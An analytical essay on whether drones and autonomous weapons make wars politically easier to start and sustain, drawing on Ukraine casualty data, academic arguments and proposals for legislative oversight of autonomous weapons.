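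Drones have made the front deadlier for anyone who has to be there. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russians killed or severely wounded in September and attributed about 70 percent of these losses to drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Ukraine has reason to report high figures, and its units earn points for each verified hit and can exchange them for equipment. But CSIS cites estimates that put the share caused by drones even higher.

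Russia still takes ground by sending small groups of infantry across a zone 20 to 40 kilometres deep that drones watch constantly. The same drones make it hard to evacuate the wounded. Kyiv Independent's *Why more Russians are reportedly dying in Ukraine than ever before* (2026) reports Zelensky's claim that 62 percent of Russian casualties are now deaths, compared with about 35 percent until 2025, according to a source in his office. The newspaper could not verify the figures.

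Ukraine is fighting for survival against a larger army that also has drones, so its losses are a poor guide to what a rich state would lose in a war of choice against a poorly armed enemy. They do suggest that, even with machines fighting, people remain on the battlefield as long as one side needs them to take ground and the other needs them to hold it.

Ukrainian officials estimate that machines could eventually replace up to a third of the infantry, according to Srugim's *צבא של רובוטים* (2026), an Israeli news report. Using robots for most front-line supply would take 150,000 to 200,000 vehicles a year, three to four times the 50,000 that Zelensky wants by the end of 2026. Even a robot that holds a trench needs people to repair it, supply it and replace it when a drone hits it.

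Governing a captured population is harder still. Armed drones can stop people from moving through a town, but an occupier also has to find out who killed a mayor, settle land disputes and persuade the town's officials to come to work. Lyall and Wilson argued that mechanised armies already learn too little from local people. Cameras would collect much information, but residents may be even less willing to confide in a robot than in a foreign soldier. Machines should therefore help most with aims that force alone can achieve, such as destroying a fleet, and least with aims that require the other side to comply, which Sullivan found major powers usually fail to achieve.

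### Would leaders choose war more often?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes it politically easier to start a war. To show that this danger doesn't depend on malfunctions, they assume that the weapons follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers would, which they call optimistic. On their account, better weapons make the problem worse, because a leader who trusts the machines has less reason to hesitate.

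In a war against a much weaker opponent, the attacker would lose few people, so its leaders would face less opposition at home. The weaker side could no longer pressure those leaders by killing soldiers, and might turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians instead.

A war between equal powers is riskier for both sides, whoever does the fighting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to make small clashes between such powers more likely, because losing machines to test a rival seems tolerable. Any such clash could grow into a larger war. The powers would also race to build more and better weapons, for fear of falling behind.

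Machines could make each war less deadly and still increase total deaths if they made wars more frequent. Suppose a war fought by soldiers kills 10,000 people and the same war fought by machines kills 4,000. If two wars fought by soldiers became six fought by machines, total deaths would rise from 20,000 to 24,000. In this example, machines reduce total deaths only if they lead to fewer than two and a half times as many wars.

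The argument is plausible, but it comes close to treating soldiers' deaths as the only thing that makes war politically difficult. Most Americans opposed the Iran war before many American soldiers had died in it, and experiments have found that drones make people only slightly more willing to use force, if at all. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a leader can continue a war the public dislikes if few of the country's own soldiers are dying.

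The later paper *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how the weapons could fail. A robot guarding a border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back. Governments may also look for conflicts in which to test weapons, because peacetime exercises can't show how AI will perform in combat. Both could lead to war for reasons that have little to do with what voters think of casualties.

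### The case that people will still be needed

The American military has expected technology to replace soldiers before. *Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson, 2025, Texas National Security Review) recalls that newspapers wrote of "push-button warfare" after 1945, and that within a few years American infantry were dug in on Korean hillsides. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American commander described a new way of war using technologies that had recently been science fiction. The United States later had more than 100,000 troops in Iraq and as many in Afghanistan.

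Ferguson, a US Army major, agrees that machines will make wars easier to start, but he expects those wars to be harder to finish and just as messy. He starts from the Greek historian Thucydides, whose Athenian envoys say that fear, honour and interest drive states to war. Machines have none of these motives, so they can't make a war more moderate than the people who direct them. Destroying equipment has rarely forced a government to accept terms, and an enemy who wants to break a country's will has to make its people suffer. If there are no soldiers within reach, the enemy will attack the civilians who build the weapons or the staff who operate them. In 2024 American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill the head of a German company that was arming Ukraine.

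He concludes that the United States should stop shrinking its army in the hope that drones will make up the difference. The fighting in Ukraine supports him so far, since both armies still depend on infantry despite using huge numbers of drones. But earlier technologies needed people to operate them at the front, and autonomous weapons may not, so the historical pattern might not hold.

His argument is also mainly about wars for survival between well-matched powers. It applies less clearly to wars of choice against weak opponents, where one of his own examples counts against it. The United States carried out at least 108 air strikes in Somalia between 2017 and 2019 and killed about 800 members of the militant group al-Shabaab. Hardly anyone at home discussed the strikes, and no large army had to follow.

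Ferguson foresees two possible outcomes of a war with few friendly deaths. The public might put too little pressure on the government to end it, or the war might become a long stalemate that the public refuses to accept. Which one happens would depend on what other burdens the war placed on people.

### What a war without soldiers would still cost

Small machines are cheap. News Anyway reports that Ukraine's defence ministry spent about $330 million to supply front-line units with more than 181,000 drones, robots and electronic warfare systems in the first months of 2026, or roughly $1,800 each. A state that attacks a distant country also needs ships, long-range aircraft, bases and air defences, which is why the Iran war cost the United States nearly $50 billion in under nine months. A government can hide much of this by borrowing, but it is harder to hide a rise in fuel prices like the one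 that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. An enemy can cause such a rise without killing any soldiers.

Civilian deaths would also continue. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that an AI system that identifies targets well in one kind of terrain can fail in another, and that its users may not notice. Ferguson cites figures that put civilians at between 1 and 36 percent of the casualties of American drone strikes from 2002 to 2020. Voters can learn little from so wide a range about whether the strikes were careful.

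Merom's moral objection would therefore remain even if no friendly soldiers died, but only among people who knew what the machines were doing. An army without soldiers at the front would have fewer witnesses who might talk to a reporter or a court. Some of the best-known evidence against past wars came from soldiers, including the photographs an army photographer took at My Lai. The machines' recordings could also serve as evidence, but the government would control them.

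People behind the front would become more important targets. Enemy fire and accidents killed 23 Americans in the Iran war, though there was no ground invasion. In Ukraine, a specialised Russian unit called Rubikon hunts the operators of Ukrainian drones. Operators can work from farther away, but cheap drones can now travel far too, and a defender may run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones. Ukraine has had that problem with the missiles it uses to stop Russian ones.

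Ukraine has also shown how a weaker state can bring a war home to a stronger one. CSIS reports that Ukrainian long-range strikes have reached Moscow, St Petersburg and an air base more than 6,000 kilometres from Kyiv. The strikes have caused petrol shortages in parts of Russia and led Russian authorities in Crimea to close beaches and summer camps. Putin scaled back his annual military parade in May 2026, partly because he feared such strikes. Russians also face higher taxes and grocery prices, largely because of the war.

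Putin has nevertheless given no public sign that he will stop. An elected leader might have to, but attacks on the homeland can also strengthen support for a war by persuading civilians that it is necessary. After the attacks of September 2001, Americans rallied behind President Bush and backed an invasion of Afghanistan that few would have considered a month earlier.

### Does risking no lives look weak?

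A government that risks only machines may find it harder to convince its enemy that it is serious. Political scientists call a threat a costly signal if it involves a sacrifice that a bluffing government would be unwilling to make. Sending 50,000 soldiers to a border is a costly signal because many of them could die there. Sending 50,000 robots instead would show that the government has them, but not that it is willing to accept deaths among its own soldiers.

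In *Flying to Fail* (2019), the political scientist Abigail Post found that threats backed by aircraft were less likely to make an opponent give in than threats backed by riskier military moves, such as sending ground troops. She argues that because aircraft put few lives at risk, an opponent can reasonably suspect that the threatening state doesn't care enough to do more.

Amy Zegart, also a political scientist, argues the opposite about armed drones in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020). A weak state that fights a strong one usually hopes to hold out until the strong state's public tires of the war. Drones give the weak state less reason to hold out, because a government that loses little by fighting can continue for years. Zegart supports this partly with a survey of foreign military officers, who put less faith in costly signals than theorists had assumed.

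Post and Zegart may both be right, because they are concerned with different decisions. A government facing a threat must judge whether an attack will come, and the lack of sacrifice gives it reason to doubt the threat. Once the attack has begun, the government must judge how long the attacker will continue, and an attacker that sacrifices little will probably continue for a long time. If so, machines would be poor at preventing wars through threats and better at wearing an enemy down.

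Being able to punish an enemy indefinitely doesn't ensure that he will give in. Yugoslavia gave in after 78 days of bombing in 1999, but the militants in Pakistan's border areas did not after 14 years of drone strikes, and Iran has not accepted Trump's terms after nine months. The enemy may also suspect that voters will care at least as much about money and fuel prices as they did about soldiers' deaths. If he is right, holding out is still a sensible plan.

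### The model without friendly deaths

The earlier model, in which a government fights on if p × V > M + w × D, can show when these remaining costs would be enough to make it stop. The numbers here are again invented. In the first example, the expected value of fighting on, p × V, was 0.6 × 100 = 60. The government quit because the total cost was 70, with 20 for the material cost M and 50 for the weighted expected deaths w × D.

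If machines do all the fighting, D is zero. The cost falls to 20, below the expected value of 60, so the government keeps fighting.

Now suppose the machines are expensive and the enemy destroys many of them, so that M rises to 45. The enemy also attacks bases, shipping and cities. These attacks need a new term, R, for the political cost of retaliation, and the government fights on if

p × V > M + w × D + R

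If R is 20, the total is 45 + 0 + 20 = 65. That is more than 60, so the government quits even though none of its soldiers has died. Either change alone would have left the total below 60, at 45 with only the higher material cost and 40 with only retaliation. In this example, the government quits only if the war is expensive and the enemy can hit back.

The example assumes that the people who can remove the leader bear the material cost. Caverley argues that they often don't, because richer people pay most of the taxes. If the middle voter pays 40 percent of the average tax bill, as in the earlier example, a leader who follows that voter counts the material cost as 18 instead of 45. The total is then 38, and the war continues. The leader can't discount higher prices in the same way, because everyone has to buy fuel.

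Retaliation could also raise V, the value voters place on victory. If an attack on a city raised V to 150, the expected value of fighting would be 90, and the government would fight on despite costs totaling 65. The enemy's best option in this model is to make the war expensive without making it seem necessary, which closing a shipping lane may do better than bombing a capital.

Whether an opponent can impose costs matters more than whether it is equal or weaker. The United States is vastly stronger than both Al-Shabaab and Iran, but only Iran could raise American fuel prices.

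### Who gains most

A side with more resources can buy more of everything, including the factories that replace lost machines. Ukraine contracted 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, which no guerrilla movement could do. Rich states also have satellites and long-range aircraft, and they can afford machines that cost millions of dollars each. The Valkyrie, an uncrewed American combat aircraft, was supposed to cost $2 million to $5 million, far less than a crewed fighter. At the Hornet's price, a poorer army could buy at least 330 small attack drones for the cost of one Valkyrie.

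Autonomous weapons technology is hard to keep from weaker states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that much of the necessary software is free and that the chips need not be very powerful. The V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, needs a computer that performs about 100 trillion operations a second. When they wrote, American export controls applied only to chips at least 48 times as powerful. They expect autonomous weapons to spread widely whatever governments do to restrict AI hardware or research.

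Ukraine's experience suggests that cheap weapons can greatly help the weaker side. The commander of its drone forces told *The Economist* that his units, with 2 percent of the armed forces' personnel, account for more than a third of Russian losses, according to Dagens' *Up to 9 out of 10 Russian soldiers killed* (2026). He has reason to praise his own units, and Ukraine has money and weapons from rich allies that most weak states would lack. The Hornet, for example, comes from a partnership between Ukrainian and American companies.

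Cheap drones have so far been better at stopping an army than at helping one advance. CSIS found that Russia's recent offensives moved forward 50 to 90 metres a day, and that Ukraine's main counterattack was no faster. If this lasts, a rich state will be able to bomb a weak one more cheaply but may find it harder to occupy. It would gain most in wars where it wants to punish an enemy or destroy something and then leave. Its advantage could grow if it found a cheap way to shoot down small drones, which both sides in Ukraine are trying to do.

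### Proposals to keep leaders accountable

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose deliberately keeping some soldiers at risk. Under their 2024 proposal, states would not send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield, and would not create combat units made up entirely of such weapons. The soldiers could fight alongside the machines or carry out separate operations in the same area. Ukraine could comply easily because its infantry is already at the front. The rule would mainly restrict states that wanted to send machines abroad and keep all their people at home.

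A rule requiring governments to keep some soldiers in the war zone is morally difficult because it would expose them to avoidable danger, partly so that their possible deaths would make voters pay attention. Few parents would accept that, and few politicians would defend it during a war. A government could also satisfy the rule with a handful of technicians in a well-protected base. In their 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues favour shared international standards for testing the weapons over fixed rules about human control. Such standards might prevent accidents, but they would not make leaders answer for a war in which the weapons worked as intended.

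Two of their other 2024 proposals are easier to defend. One is for governments to publish detailed reports on how they use autonomous weapons and to give independent observers and journalists access to operations. The other is for states to agree on definitions of autonomy, because "human in the loop" can now describe someone who presses a button with little idea of what target the machine has selected or why.

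Legislatures could require earlier notice. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that a government notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber weapon that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable harm to civilians. Members could question the reviewers in closed session, because a false story is harder to maintain under questioning than in a written summary. The public would receive a censored version of the findings.

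Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one of the six could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude information about current operations. Malik and colleagues do not settle whether legislators would be willing to do the work, and they know of no direct test of their assumption that a false story is harder to maintain under questioning.

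Their proposal is about software, but it could also apply to armed drones and robots. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending American forces into hostilities. But in 2011, Obama's lawyers interpreted "hostilities" to exclude a bombing campaign that put few Americans in danger. Congress could close that gap by defining hostilities by the force the United States uses, whether or not any American is at risk.

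Notification would help most with wars the public doesn't know about, such as a covert drone campaign. It would have changed little in the Iran war, which Congress knew about and voted on more than a dozen times. A war tax of the kind Kreps has studied might restrain a leader more, because money would be one of the main costs left. For the same reason, a president with an army of machines would probably try to avoid the tax, as Johnson did during the Vietnam War.
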